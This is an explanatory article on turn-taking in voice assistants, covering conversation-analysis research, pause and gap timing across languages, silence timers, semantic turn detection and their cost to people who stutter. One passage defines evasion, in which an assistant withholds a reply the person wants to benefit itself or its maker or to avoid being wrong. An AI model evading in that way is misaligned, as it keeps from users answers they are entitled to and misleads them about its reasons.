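# When a conversational AI should stay silent or hold back a response

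## What does it mean for a conversational AI to hold back?

Conversational AI is software that talks with people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. Speaking to it has become common, and OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice features. Developers have worked mainly on making these systems answer well and quickly. Holding back is a different skill, which means waiting, staying silent or saying less because that serves the person better than an immediate, full reply.

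Suppose a man tells his voice assistant, "My mother died on Sunday. I was going to drive up that morning, and then I..." He pauses for three seconds. Just as he draws breath to go on, the assistant says it is very sorry for his loss and lists five things that can help in the first weeks of grief. He listens to the list and never finishes telling it about Sunday morning.

The advice may have been sound, but it came while he was still in the middle of something, and he had not asked for any. Those are separate faults, and an assistant could easily commit one without the other.

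### The vocabulary of turns

Most of the terms come from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, and in particular from the 1974 article *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, and the floor is the right to speak at a given moment. The man takes the floor when he says "My mother", and his turn continues into the sentence he leaves unfinished. A pause is a silence within a turn, after which the same speaker goes on, while a gap is a silence between one speaker's turn and the next speaker's. The man meant his three seconds of silence as a pause. If he had said "and then I didn't go" and the assistant had answered that, the same three seconds would have been a gap.

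Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, use a working definition that names a silence by who speaks after it. A pause has the same speaker on both sides, and a gap has different ones. In the kitchen, the assistant turned the man's pause into a gap by speaking, so anyone who read the log afterwards would see an ordinary change of speaker. It was actually a takeover, which means starting to speak during the other person's pause. To hold is to leave the floor with the other person during a silence.

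Latency is the time from the end of the person's speech to the system's first word, which here was three seconds. *A Survey of Recent Advances on Turn-taking Modeling in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) cites latencies of 700 to 1,000 milliseconds for spoken dialogue systems and describes even those as unnatural. The system's reply to the man was slow by comparison, but it still came too early.

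A backchannel is a brief listening sound, such as "mm-hm", that does not claim a turn to speak. A friend at the table might have said "oh no" after the first sentence, and the man would have carried on. Not every short utterance is a backchannel. In some examples from *Duplex-MPE* (2026), a test of voice models in conversations among several parties, the judge did not penalise a 0.61-second "Got it" or a 0.90-second "I'm glad to hear" at moments that called for silence. It did penalise a 0.48-second "Ask me", because that was an attempt to steer the conversation.

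A full-duplex model is a speech model that listens and speaks at once and can choose at every moment to say nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the announcement of a full-duplex model for ChatGPT, contrasts it with the company's earlier voice mode, which waited for a silence before replying and so could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn. A full-duplex assistant in the kitchen could have murmured "mm" while the man was talking and stopped its list the moment he tried to resume. But a system described as full-duplex may not be able to do either. In *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count more than a dozen systems that claim the label and find that their abilities differ a good deal.

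### Four ways of holding back

**Waiting for the person to finish.** The man needed this first. "And then I..." is half a sentence, and anyone who understands the words can tell that more is coming. Lu and colleagues give almost the same example, a speaker who says "I want to..." and falls silent, where the required response is to wait. A system that only times the silence can't tell that the sentence is unfinished. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) points out that people often stop in mid-sentence, so any fixed limit produces either long delays or frequent interruptions.

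However, a person can complete a sentence and still have more to say, as the man plainly did after "My mother died on Sunday." In such cases, it helps if the person can say in advance what he wants. The man could have begun with "let me get all of this out first". *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice model whose record of the conversation can include a temporary agreement, such as waiting until the user gives a signal, that overrides the default timing.

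Holding back can mean **staying silent after the person has finished**. Suppose someone ends a story with "and then I didn't go," and his voice drops. A friend could reply now, but might still say nothing for a while. The speaker may or may not then add something.

Research on voice systems rarely considers that a system might be right to say nothing after a user finishes a turn. Castillo-López and colleagues note the conventional assumption that a system should take the turn as soon as the previous speaker releases it. Lu and colleagues sort conversational moments by their timing, by what the user is doing and by what the system should do, and choose six as test cases. None of the six is a case where the user finishes a turn and the system should stay silent. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) replays recorded human conversations to voice systems and compares the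 systems' behaviour with the original listener's. It includes a finished turn only if the listener replied within three seconds, so it also omits turns the listener left unanswered. A system that replied to every finished turn could therefore do well on either set of cases.

**Letting speech pass.** Some speech needs no answer or is meant for somebody else. If the man's sister looks in and he tells her, "No, I'm fine, two minutes," the assistant should not reply.

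Assistants do reply when no reply is wanted, and people have learned to work around it. For *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) filmed visitors with a talking robot in a French museum in 2022 and people using ChatGPT's earlier voice mode at home in 2025. In one scene, a visitor tries to end the conversation with "salut", which can mean goodbye or hello in French. The robot takes it as a greeting and starts again with "bonjour". In another, card players getting instructions from a phone talk to each other quietly so that the phone won't join in. The paper shows that people have to restrain their own speech when the machine doesn't hold back, but it closely analyzes only a few scenes, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Both machines also relied on silence to detect the end of a turn.

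Even a human can find it hard to tell who is being spoken to. If the man complains to his sister that "this thing keeps giving me lists", he is talking about the assistant, not to it. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction as a category in its test of group conversation. Three people read transcripts from the television series *Friends* and judged whether a given character should speak next. When the others had mentioned the character without addressing him or her, the three were right only 28 per cent of the time on average. "Right" meant agreeing with the script about who spoke next, and a remark from the character might have done no harm. Still, the result suggests that a transcript often doesn't make clear who is being spoken to.

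An assistant can hold back by **saying less in its reply**. It might have said "I'm so sorry. What happened on Sunday?" and left out the five tips. That reply is brief and lets the man continue. Good timing is no substitute for saying less, because an assistant could wait until the man had told the whole story and still read him the list.

Whether less is better depends heavily on what the person asked for. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 289 moments in ten videos of real or simulated counselling when the listener's timing served a purpose. In the most common ones, listeners were giving people information they wanted or checking their own understanding. Long silences that made room for strong feeling were rare, and listeners answered explicit requests for information without any deliberate silence. If the man had asked how to register a death, a list would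 have been the right response.

### What can pass for restraint

A voice system can appear to hold back when it is only slow to respond. Bastani and Modarressi played 300 recorded pauses to several voice systems, and one of them, Grok Voice, started to speak during only 7 per cent of the pauses. Its first words came a median of 3.9 seconds after the pause began, and in 86 per cent of cases the person had already resumed speaking. The reply was already under way during the pause, and Bastani and Modarressi attribute the 7 per cent figure to slowness. A faster version of the same system, set up in the same way, would have interrupted more.

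Conversely, people often mistake a silent machine for a broken one, as Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues note in *Silent Connection*, a 2026 position paper. The test *τ-Voice* (2026) builds that reaction into its simulated customers. If the agent stays silent for a while on its turn, the caller is instructed to ask "Hello? Are you still there?", and after two such attempts to show frustration and hang up. This is reasonable for a call about a bill. But when the man in the kitchen finishes speaking and hears nothing for ten seconds, he has less to judge by, since the assistant may be leaving him room or the connection may have dropped.

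A friend's face can show what their silence means. A machine lacks that sign, so Vafafar and colleagues propose that it say a few words instead, such as "take your time, I'm here", and that the user control the pace. They also want a rule for breaking the silence when the person seems to be in danger, because silence that one person finds supportive can feel like neglect to another. A reassurance spoken at the wrong moment is itself an interruption, a drawback they do not discuss at length.

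Refusal and abstention are easier to tell from silence because both are replies. An assistant refuses when it declines to do what the person asked, usually because a rule forbids it. It abstains when it openly declines to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* treats refusing and remaining silent as separate options for its model, along with answering, using a tool and asking for clarification. Suppose the man asks, "Would she have lived if I'd gone?" The assistant abstains honestly if it says "I can't know that", and refuses if it says "I'm not able to discuss medical questions".

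An assistant that says "That sounds so painful" and stops is hard to classify. This is a decent way to reply with less after a user says "and then I didn't go", but after a direct question it may be evasion, which means withholding a reply the person wants and should get, either to benefit the system or its maker or to avoid being wrong. The user can't tell the difference from the words alone. Users also can't always tell why a voice assistant has stopped speaking. OpenAI describes safeguards for GPT‑Live that can steer the model towards a safer response while it is speaking or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

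### Why typing is easier

In text chat, the software rarely has to guess whether the user has finished or is talking to someone else, because the user presses "send". The man could type "and then I" and put the phone down for ten minutes, and no advice would appear. His remark to his sister would never reach the assistant. But many people send one thought as several short messages, and the assistant may reply after the first.

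After a user presses send, a chat program still has to decide how much to say. It can respond to a sentence about a death with five tips, and it normally answers every message, including those that need no answer. The pace of replies may matter too. In a test of text chat by Jiang and colleagues, people rated an agent that varied its pauses to suit their messages as more human-like and smoother to talk with than one that kept the same pace.

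### Speed is easy to count

Developers can calculate latency by subtracting one timestamp from another, and can average it over any number of calls. A fast reply also makes a good impression in a short trial. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, which offers the model to other developers, advertises lower voice latency in a heading and offers visitors a time-limited demonstration.

OpenAI appears to care about more than speed. On the same page, it encourages visitors to hesitate and to talk briefly to someone nearby, and in the earlier announcement it promised a model that waits while the user thinks. To support that promise, it reported that people strongly preferred GPT‑Live to its predecessor in conversations of five to ten minutes, on measures including turn-taking and interruptions. This is evidence about ordinary talk, but such conversations probably contain few silences like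 the one in the kitchen.

The value of that silence depended on what the man was about to say or feel, and nobody could find that out once the assistant had spoken. He may have been about to admit that he and his mother had quarrelled, or to ask for help with the first weeks. Bastani and Modarressi avoid this problem by using recorded conversations between two people, where the outcome is already known. The speaker stopped, the listener kept quiet, and the speaker went on. A system that talks at that point does something the human listener did not, even if its latency is low.

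However, their recordings are lively, casual chats. Half the pauses last less than a second and nine in ten last less than 2.3 seconds, so the man's three seconds would be among the longest. The method also depends on the speaker continuing. If nobody speaks within five seconds, the labelling software marks the end of a turn, so a man who needed to sit in silence for a minute would count as having finished.

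## How do people know when to speak and when to wait?

In the languages researchers have measured, the next speaker typically starts about a fifth of a second after the last one stops, and quite often a little before. While the other person is still talking, listeners work out where the turn could end, which lets them time their start this closely.

### The rules for changing speaker

Most later research builds on the account that Sacks and colleagues drew from tape recordings of ordinary conversation. Speakers build a turn out of units, which can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Partway through a unit, listeners can usually tell roughly what it will take to complete it. The point where the unit could be complete is called a transition-relevance place, and another person may start speaking there. "My mother died on Sunday" reaches one at "Sunday", but "And then I..." doesn't,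 however long the speaker stays silent afterwards.

At each such place, three options come up in a fixed order:

1. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. Nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has chosen nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may continue but doesn't have to.

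If the speaker continues, the same options apply at the next place where the turn could end, and this repeats until someone else takes a turn.

The order helps to explain why gaps are short. A listener who wants to speak has to start before the speaker goes on or, in a group, before someone else starts. The pressure is weaker when only two people are talking. Sacks and colleagues point out that if the speaker hasn't asked for an answer, the only listener can let a possible ending go by and still be sure of a turn later. An assistant alone with its user is in this position, so it can usually wait without losing the chance to speak.

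Sometimes nobody takes the next turn, and Sacks and colleagues call the resulting silence a lapse. In their example, two people chat about shoes, an unproductive weekend and a sweater, with silences of 14 and 90 seconds. Neither had asked the other anything just before those silences, so neither was expected to reply. If one had asked a question, the silence would have been attributed to the person who had to answer.

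Whether a silence is a pause or a gap depends on who speaks next, so nobody can be certain which it is while it lasts. In the kitchen, the assistant could appropriately have spoken after "Sunday", but it wasn't obliged to.

A speaker is entitled to only one unit at a time, so telling a story requires an extra arrangement. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, describe a speaker who says she forgot to mention the two best things that happened to her that day. Her listener asks what they were, which gives her room to tell both. During a story, listeners let possible endings pass, often with a backchannel such as "mm hm", which frequently overlaps with the story without disturbing it. Levinson and Torreira examined 200 overlaps from American telephone calls and found that 73 per cent involved a backchannel or a brief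 word of agreement.

### Answers in ten languages

These rules came mainly from English conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the timing holds elsewhere by comparing ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. Using video recordings of informal talk, the researchers timed how soon a response began after each yes/no question ended. A nod or an audible breath before speaking counted as the start of a response. A response that began before the question ended got a negative value.

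The average across the whole sample was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review that summarises the study. Levinson and Torreira list the averages by language:

| Language | Average time to respond (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 |
| Yélî-Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 |
| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
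| English | 236 |
| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 |
| Danish | 468 |

In all ten languages, people responded sooner when they confirmed the question with a "yes" than when they said "no", when they nodded rather than spoke, and when the questioner was looking at them.

Yes/no questions are a narrow sample of conversation, since they oblige somebody to reply. But *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that Stivers and colleagues found no significant difference in timing between question-and-answer pairs and a random sample of speaker changes in Dutch. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* describes a similar check on a much larger set of American telephone calls, counting every change of speaker. The median interval was 130 milliseconds when two men talked and 30 when two women did. Researchers have also found the usual 200-millisecond interval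 in sign languages, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so the speed doesn't depend on the voice.

### Why listeners have to predict

A person who has a vowel ready to say needs at least about 200 milliseconds to produce it after a signal. Levinson and Torreira give estimates from picture-naming experiments for each step in producing a word: 175 milliseconds to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them into syllables and 145 to prepare the movements of speech. These steps add up to 600 milliseconds for one word. People need about 1,500 milliseconds before they start describing a simple scene in a sentence.

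If listeners started planning their replies only when the other person stopped, the gaps between turns would be at least three times as long as they are. Levinson and Torreira conclude that people plan their replies while the other person is still talking, and so have to predict what that person will say and when they will finish.

A live quiz experiment suggests that people start preparing an answer as soon as they know enough to give one, even if the question isn't finished. Bögels and colleagues recorded contestants' brain activity while they heard questions such as "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" Here the clue, "007", comes halfway through, but in other versions it came at the end. In both cases, the recordings showed activity associated with preparing to speak within half a second of the clue. The researchers could distinguish this from activity associated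 with understanding the question because they had also tested people who only had to remember the questions.

Heldner and Edlund doubt that turn-taking is as exact as this argument assumes. In their Dutch recordings, 40 per cent of speaker changes involved some overlap, and in fewer than 1 per cent did the next speaker start within ten milliseconds of the moment the previous one stopped. Across their Dutch, English and Swedish material, between 41 and 45 per cent of changes came after a silence of more than 200 milliseconds. They argue that in those cases the next speaker could simply have reacted when the other person stopped.

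Levinson and Torreira reply that a silence takes time to recognise. A consonant such as "p" or "t" can contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to be sure that speech has stopped. Choosing between even two prepared responses takes another 350. A reply triggered by silence would therefore begin after about 550 milliseconds, but 70 to 82 per cent of speaker changes happen within 500. This is a good argument against silence as the usual trigger, but it does not rule out Heldner and Edlund's other suggestion, that people react to the sound of the voice just before it stops. Levinson and Torreira accept that listeners use such cues.

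People seem to rely mostly on grammar and wording to predict when a speaker will finish. De Ruiter and colleagues played turns from Dutch conversations and asked listeners to press a button when they expected each turn to end. Listeners did just as well when the experimenters removed the changes in pitch, but clearly worse when they could hear the changes in pitch and not the words.

Even so, the speaker's voice helps listeners tell when a turn is ending. In a later experiment, listeners heard questions such as "So you're a student?" and "So you're a student at Radboud University?" In the short question, the last syllable of "student" rose higher in pitch and lasted longer. When the experimenters spliced that "student" into the long question, listeners often pressed the button too early. When the experimenters cut the long question off after "student", the words formed a complete question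 but the voice did not sound final, and listeners took about 400 milliseconds to react, compared with about 100 when the voice did sound final.

Listeners also consider whether the speaker has finished what they were doing, such as answering a question or telling a story. "I was going to drive up that morning" is a complete sentence, and the man's voice might even have fallen at the end of it, but listeners would still expect him to say what happened instead.

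*Universal Properties of Interaction* notes that a listener who has planned a reply early has to hold it until there are signs that the speaker's turn is ending. People therefore use a little restraint in nearly every exchange to hold back a reply they have already prepared.

### What people hear in a delay

People normally answer promptly, so others draw conclusions from a delay. In a telephone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, he answers his own question with "Probably not."

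In recorded conversations, Kendrick and Torreira found that a plain "yes" to a request or an offer becomes less likely after 300 milliseconds, and that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome responses. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which a delay gave an impression of reluctance or disagreement, including Roberts and Francis (2013), which looked for the longest silence that people tolerate after a request. According to Levinson and Torreira, listeners start to draw such conclusions after about 600 milliseconds.

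Gail Jefferson, who wrote the 1974 rules with two colleagues, proposed in 1989 that ordinary conversation has a "standard maximum" silence of about one second. This describes what people usually allow, and the couple with the sweater went far beyond it. Fenner (2024) points out in *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* that the maximum also doesn't hold in psychotherapy.

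A delay doesn't necessarily mean reluctance. Meyer, Alday and colleagues (2018), in *Working Together*, asked people yes/no questions in a laboratory and found that they responded faster when the answer was easy to plan. Someone who takes a second to answer may be about to refuse or may be thinking, and the person waiting often can't tell which. When a voice system takes most of a second to reply, the delay is already long enough that people would suspect another person of hesitating.

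### Strangers and friends

In 2022, Templeton and colleagues also reported that people enjoyed conversations more, and felt more connected to their partners, when the gaps between turns were shorter. To test whether the timing itself mattered, they altered the gaps in recorded conversations and played the recordings to other people. These listeners judged the speakers to be more connected when the gaps were shorter, even though the words were the same.

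People can reply quickly and still be listening. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* (2025) reports that people whom observers rated as better listeners also replied somewhat faster. The correlation is modest, but it is evidence against treating a slow reply as a sign of attention.

Templeton and colleagues then studied gaps longer than two seconds. They recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends, mostly students, at a café table in a laboratory. Afterwards, each person watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

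Friends had more long gaps than strangers did. Strangers felt less connected as they entered a long gap and less connected still as they came out of it. They also enjoyed the conversation less when it had more long gaps. Friends felt more connected going into a long gap, with no reliable change coming out. Three raters who did not know which pairs were friends watched 100 clips and found the strangers' silences more awkward than the friends', especially the longest ones. Strangers were also more likely to change the subject after a long gap.

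The study shows that a two-second gap has no fixed meaning, even among students at the same university talking at the same table. It doesn't show that silence brings friends closer. Friends' sense of connection was already rising before the gap, so whatever they had just said may have caused both the warmth and the silence. The study also counted any time when nobody was speaking as silence, even if people were laughing. Friends laughed during more of their long gaps than strangers did, and people laughing together probably aren't waiting for each other to speak.

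### Do some cultures leave longer silences?

Travellers and anthropologists have often described some peoples as slow to reply or at ease with silence. People in the Nordic countries, for instance, have this reputation, although *The Origin of Protoconversation* notes that the reports are not based on systematic measurement.

Danish speakers were the slowest in the ten-language study, which gives the reputation some support, but they were only about a quarter of a second slower than the overall average. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to tempo that they experience small differences as dramatic ones. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the evidence on delay. If a few hundred extra milliseconds can sound like reluctance, a visitor might hear reluctance in an ordinary Danish answer.

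Some of the measured difference may also come from how researchers count. The averages for English that Levinson and Torreira list from several studies range from 236 to 480 milliseconds, a spread more than half as large as the gap between Japanese and Danish. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a more recent study of 24 languages, by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, found an average of only 59 milliseconds between turns. A ranking of languages from one study is therefore a poor guide to how long a voice system should wait in each language.

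*Expanded transition spaces* describes conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language that isn't among the ten, as slower overall than most turn-taking research has reported, with longer gaps before the next speaker starts. Longer gaps alone can't establish earlier writers' suggestion that Aboriginal Australians follow different rules for taking turns, because people can apply the same three options more slowly.

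The averages don't show whether cultures differ in how comfortable people are with silence when nobody owes a reply. Stivers and colleagues timed responses to questions, and a person who answers promptly can still be comfortable sitting with a friend for a minute when neither has anything to say. To compare that comfort across cultures, researchers would have to measure lapses in conversation, which the ten-language figures don't cover. Claims of a universal tempo are therefore well supported for answers but much less so for companionable silence.

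### Why a machine can't just time the silence

Pauses within one person's speech and gaps between speakers overlap in length, and some kinds of pause tend to be longer than gaps, so a fixed limit on silence does not separate them well. Heldner and Edlund collected figures from earlier studies, including one of Dutch conversations in which the speakers could not see each other. In that study, gaps averaged 380 milliseconds, pauses inside an utterance averaged 300, and pauses between two utterances by the same speaker averaged 520.

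When a speaker reaches a point where their turn could end, listeners get the first chance to speak, and the speaker goes on only if nobody takes it. The silence before a speaker continues should therefore tend to be longer than the silence before a listener replies. Levinson and Torreira cite a large sample of conversation in which the difference was about 140 milliseconds.

Stanford HAI's *Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022) describes voice assistants at the time as often waiting for up to a second of silence before speaking. In its example, Amazon's Alexa asks a user which historical person they would love to meet. The user hesitates, says "maybe, uh," and gets as far as "Martin Luther King J" before Alexa interrupts with a random thought about history class. The wait was too short for someone searching for a name, but it would have felt slow after a plain "yes".

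The longer a person stays silent, the more likely they are to have finished. But the listener largely decides how long a gap lasts, so a machine that waits can detect only whether the user has started again. This takes time, and a user who has finished is left waiting for a reply.

The speaker's words and voice give a conversational AI more information, and it arrives before the silence begins. Stanford researchers used both in a model that continuously estimates how soon it may speak. Heldner and Edlund argue that a machine could do reasonably well by reacting to the voice just before it stops, without predicting the whole turn as people do. They add that a sign that the speaker hasn't finished can come later than a sign that he has, because the listener uses it only to decide to stay quiet. A system that had already prepared a reply could therefore hold it back on hearing a drawn-out "and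 then I..."

The same cues might not have stopped it from responding after "My mother died on Sunday", because both the grammar and the voice could suggest that the speaker had finished.

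## Why do voice systems speak into pauses, and how can they be built to wait?

Most voice systems speak into pauses because a timer controls when they speak, rather than the model that writes the reply. Once the user has been silent for a set time, often between half a second and a second, the timer ends the turn and the system has to answer. Developers can replace the timer with a better detector of when the user has finished, or use a model that can output silence, though some of these designs only postpone the reply.

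### From silence to reply

In a cascaded voice system, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. OpenAI says ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way.

Suppose the man in the kitchen is talking to such a system and stops at "And then I..." Voice activity detection labels each short segment of audio as speech or silence. When the labels change to silence, a timer starts, and it resets if he speaks again before it runs out. Otherwise the endpointer, the component that determines when a person has finished, ends his turn, and the language model has to answer an unfinished sentence. In the simplest systems, the endpointer is just the timer.

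The baseline robot in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* waited for one second of silence, took about half a second to compose a reply and needed another second to turn it into speech. Its response times clustered around 2.6 seconds, so it would have begun its condolences just before the man's three-second pause ended.

Newer turn-based systems use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a transcript in between. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that this change at OpenAI preserved tone and pacing and made replies faster. But the model still couldn't start until a separate, much smaller turn detector had guessed that the user was done, and that detector was less able than the model to understand a sentence like the man's.

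The larger model can't override that guess by staying silent. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers using its speech-to-speech models, gives an example configuration with a 500-millisecond timer and automatic replies switched on. Here the end of detected speech triggers a response, so the model controls only what the response says. Bastani and Modarressi accordingly attribute the near-total lack of silence in the commercial systems they tested to the endpointers rather than to bad decisions by the models.

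Asking such a system to wait doesn't help much. Toback's *Be Quiet! ChatGPT Will Not Shut Up!* describes an informal test he ran on a drive, before GPT‑Live came out. He told ChatGPT not to respond until he said "please begin". It agreed, repeated the phrase back to him, and then interrupted every time he paused to think. Often it apologised for interrupting, then did it again seconds later. His instruction probably reached the language model, while the timer ran outside it. Each time the timer ran out, the model had to produce a response, and an apology was a reasonable one. Google's Gemini waited longer on the same drive. This is one person's experience, and he inferred the cause without inspecting either system, but his explanation fits OpenAI's description of its older voice mode.

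### What each timer setting costs

Bastani and Modarressi's software labelled 26,094 pauses in 176 casual English conversations. Their median length was 550 milliseconds, so a 500-millisecond timer would run out during more than half of them. The same recordings contain 19,933 ends of turns, so the speaker would have more to say about two in five times that the timer ran out. The pauses in the test itself had a much higher median length because the test left out any under 600 milliseconds.

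A 300-millisecond timer would do worse. The software ignored silences of 250 milliseconds or less, so this timer would run out during every labelled pause except those between 250 and 300 milliseconds long.

The best figures for longer timers come from Turkish. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) examined 633 pauses in six video calls, with a median length of 0.50 seconds. They calculated that a fixed timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds to interrupt no more than a tenth of those pauses.

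| Timer | Pauses in which it runs out | Wait added to every reply |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | Nearly all (English) | 0.3 s |
| 500 ms | More than half (English) | 0.5 s |
| 1,000 ms | Fewer than half (English), more than a tenth (Turkish) | 1.0 s |
| 1,380 ms | A tenth (Turkish) | 1.38 s |

The median conversation in the English recordings has 86 turns and lasts just under nine minutes. If an assistant took half of those turns, a one-second timer would add about 43 seconds of silence, on top of the time the model needs to respond. People start to hear reluctance in a delay after roughly 600 milliseconds, and the timer alone exceeds that.

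These counts slightly overstate how often a user would hear an interruption, because the user may resume before the system starts speaking, and the system may then cancel its reply. Bastani and Modarressi ran the same OpenAI model with both of the shorter timers. It spoke during 26 per cent of their selected pauses with the 300-millisecond timer and 17 per cent with the 500-millisecond one.

Replying too early can make a system's answers worse even if nobody hears the premature reply. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers using its Gemini voice models, warns that a silence timer of 100 to 200 milliseconds splits one utterance into several fragments. The model processes each fragment separately and loses the connection between them, which worsens both the transcription and the answer. Google recommends 500 to 800 milliseconds, gives the server's default as about 800, and says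 that two seconds or more makes the system feel slow. However, a sample configuration in the same guide sets the timer to 100 milliseconds, so a developer who copied it would split users' utterances in the same way.

The English recordings, all of them lively chats, probably make the timer look better than it is. When human reviewers checked some of them, they often merged turns that the software had split, so some of the silences counted as the ends of turns were pauses.

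### Who loses their turn most often

Pause lengths vary widely between people, which an average doesn't show. The best measurements concern stuttering, which affects about 1 per cent of the world's population. Someone who stutters may repeat a sound, stretch it, or hit a block, in which the next sound doesn't come and the listener hears nothing or only a gasp. An endpointer can misclassify a block as the end of a turn.

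In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues tested Apple's endpointer on voice commands recorded by 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. As well as timing pauses, the endpointer estimated whether each word was likely to be the last. Apple had set it to cut off 3 per cent of utterances from the general population. It cut off 23.8 per cent of utterances from people who stutter, and more than half for seven of the 41. People were cut off more often if they had more blocks in their speech.

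The researchers then raised the certainty the endpointer needed before ending a turn. They tuned three new settings on recordings from other people with mild, moderate and severe stutters, and tried each on the same 41 people.

| Endpointer setting | Utterances cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded in 1 case in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
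| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

So Apple could have cut off far fewer of these people without any new technology, by accepting a longer delay. An extra 1.2 seconds is worth it for someone who would otherwise be cut off in a quarter of their sentences, but not for someone who would be cut off in 3 per cent. No single setting suits both, which is a good argument for letting each person set their own. Even a personal setting would sometimes be wrong, though. Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter, and about two thirds said that their speech changes from day to day.

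The recordings are from 2022 and are mostly short commands, so they can't show how current systems handle a stutter in open conversation. But endpointers trained mainly on fluent speakers are still likely to mistake a block for the end of speech.

There is less evidence for other groups. Rudaz and colleagues cite work by Addlesee and Eshghi in which voice assistants often replied when people with dementia paused briefly mid-sentence, which frustrated them. The finding doesn't include a rate to compare with Apple's. People with aphasia, a language impairment that commonly follows a stroke, often struggle to find words, which can make them pause. Lea and colleagues list aphasia among the conditions that make speech input difficult, but they measured only stuttering.

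People speaking a second language also pause to search for words. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-teaching company Speak reports that the new model interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems did. This is a customer's early result in a product announcement, which doesn't give the original interruption rate. A fall from 50 per cent to 10 would matter much more to a learner than a fall from 5 to 1.

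### Detectors that use more than silence

Semantic turn detection also uses the speaker's words to judge when a turn is over. In OpenAI's version, a classifier estimates the probability that the user has finished and sets the length of the timer accordingly. The system waits longer if the user trails off with "ummm" than after a definite statement, when it hardly needs to wait. OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a reference page for the same interface, says this mode can make the system slower to respond.

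Developers can cap the wait with a setting that OpenAI calls eagerness. *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection.SemanticVad*, a Java documentation page, gives the caps as eight seconds for low eagerness, four for medium (the default) and two for high. After "And then I..." the classifier should report that the man probably hasn't finished. At the medium setting, the system could then wait through his whole three-second pause, but at the high setting it would reply after two seconds at most.

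However, semantic detection can also make the system more likely to interrupt him. After a complete sentence such as "My mother died on Sunday", the system might reply sooner, so if he stops for a short breath, it could cut him off before he tells the rest of the story.

Bayrak and colleagues found this weakness when they compared several programs at 1,211 silences, about half of which were pauses. Their own model, adapted to Turkish conversation, uses the transcript to estimate after each word how likely a change of speaker is. Given one real ending and one pause, it rated the ending as more final 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. A multilingual detector that the company LiveKit supplies to developers scored 54. The researchers attributed part of the difficulty to pauses after complete clauses.

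The timing of the speaker's turn was about as useful as the words. The researchers measured how long the latest stretch of speech had lasted, how long the speaker had held the floor, how many stretches the turn contained, and how long ago the other person had last held the floor. Any system with voice activity detection can calculate these with very little computation. Combining them with the words worked better than using either alone. Facial expressions and gaze also helped, but only for people whose faces appeared in the training data.

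The practical gain was small. At the same rate of interruption, adding the text model to a timer saved a little under a tenth of a second per reply, against a delay of 1.38 seconds. The study covers less than two hours of talk by six people. In Turkish, much of the evidence that a sentence is complete comes from the endings on its last word, so detectors for other languages may do better or worse.

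A detector can also use the sound of the voice. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) tests whether a detector has learned to do this by ending every clip with the same 150 milliseconds of silence, whether or not the speaker had finished. The detector then can't use the length of the silence and has to judge from the speech before it.

Voice activity projection makes predictions continuously instead of waiting for silence. The model learns from recordings of two people talking, without anyone labelling the turns, to predict which of them will be speaking over the next few moments. While the man is drawing out "and then I...", the model can already predict that he will resume speaking. It can also predict a change of speaker before he has stopped, which gives the system more time to prepare a reply.

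The experiment with the robot combined this technique with TurnGPT, a language model that estimates after each word whether the turn is about to pass. The robot prepared a reply and held it until either model predicted that the user was ending their turn. If neither did, it replied anyway after about three seconds. Its median response time fell from 2.7 seconds to 1.5, and it was also much better at telling a pause from the end of a turn.

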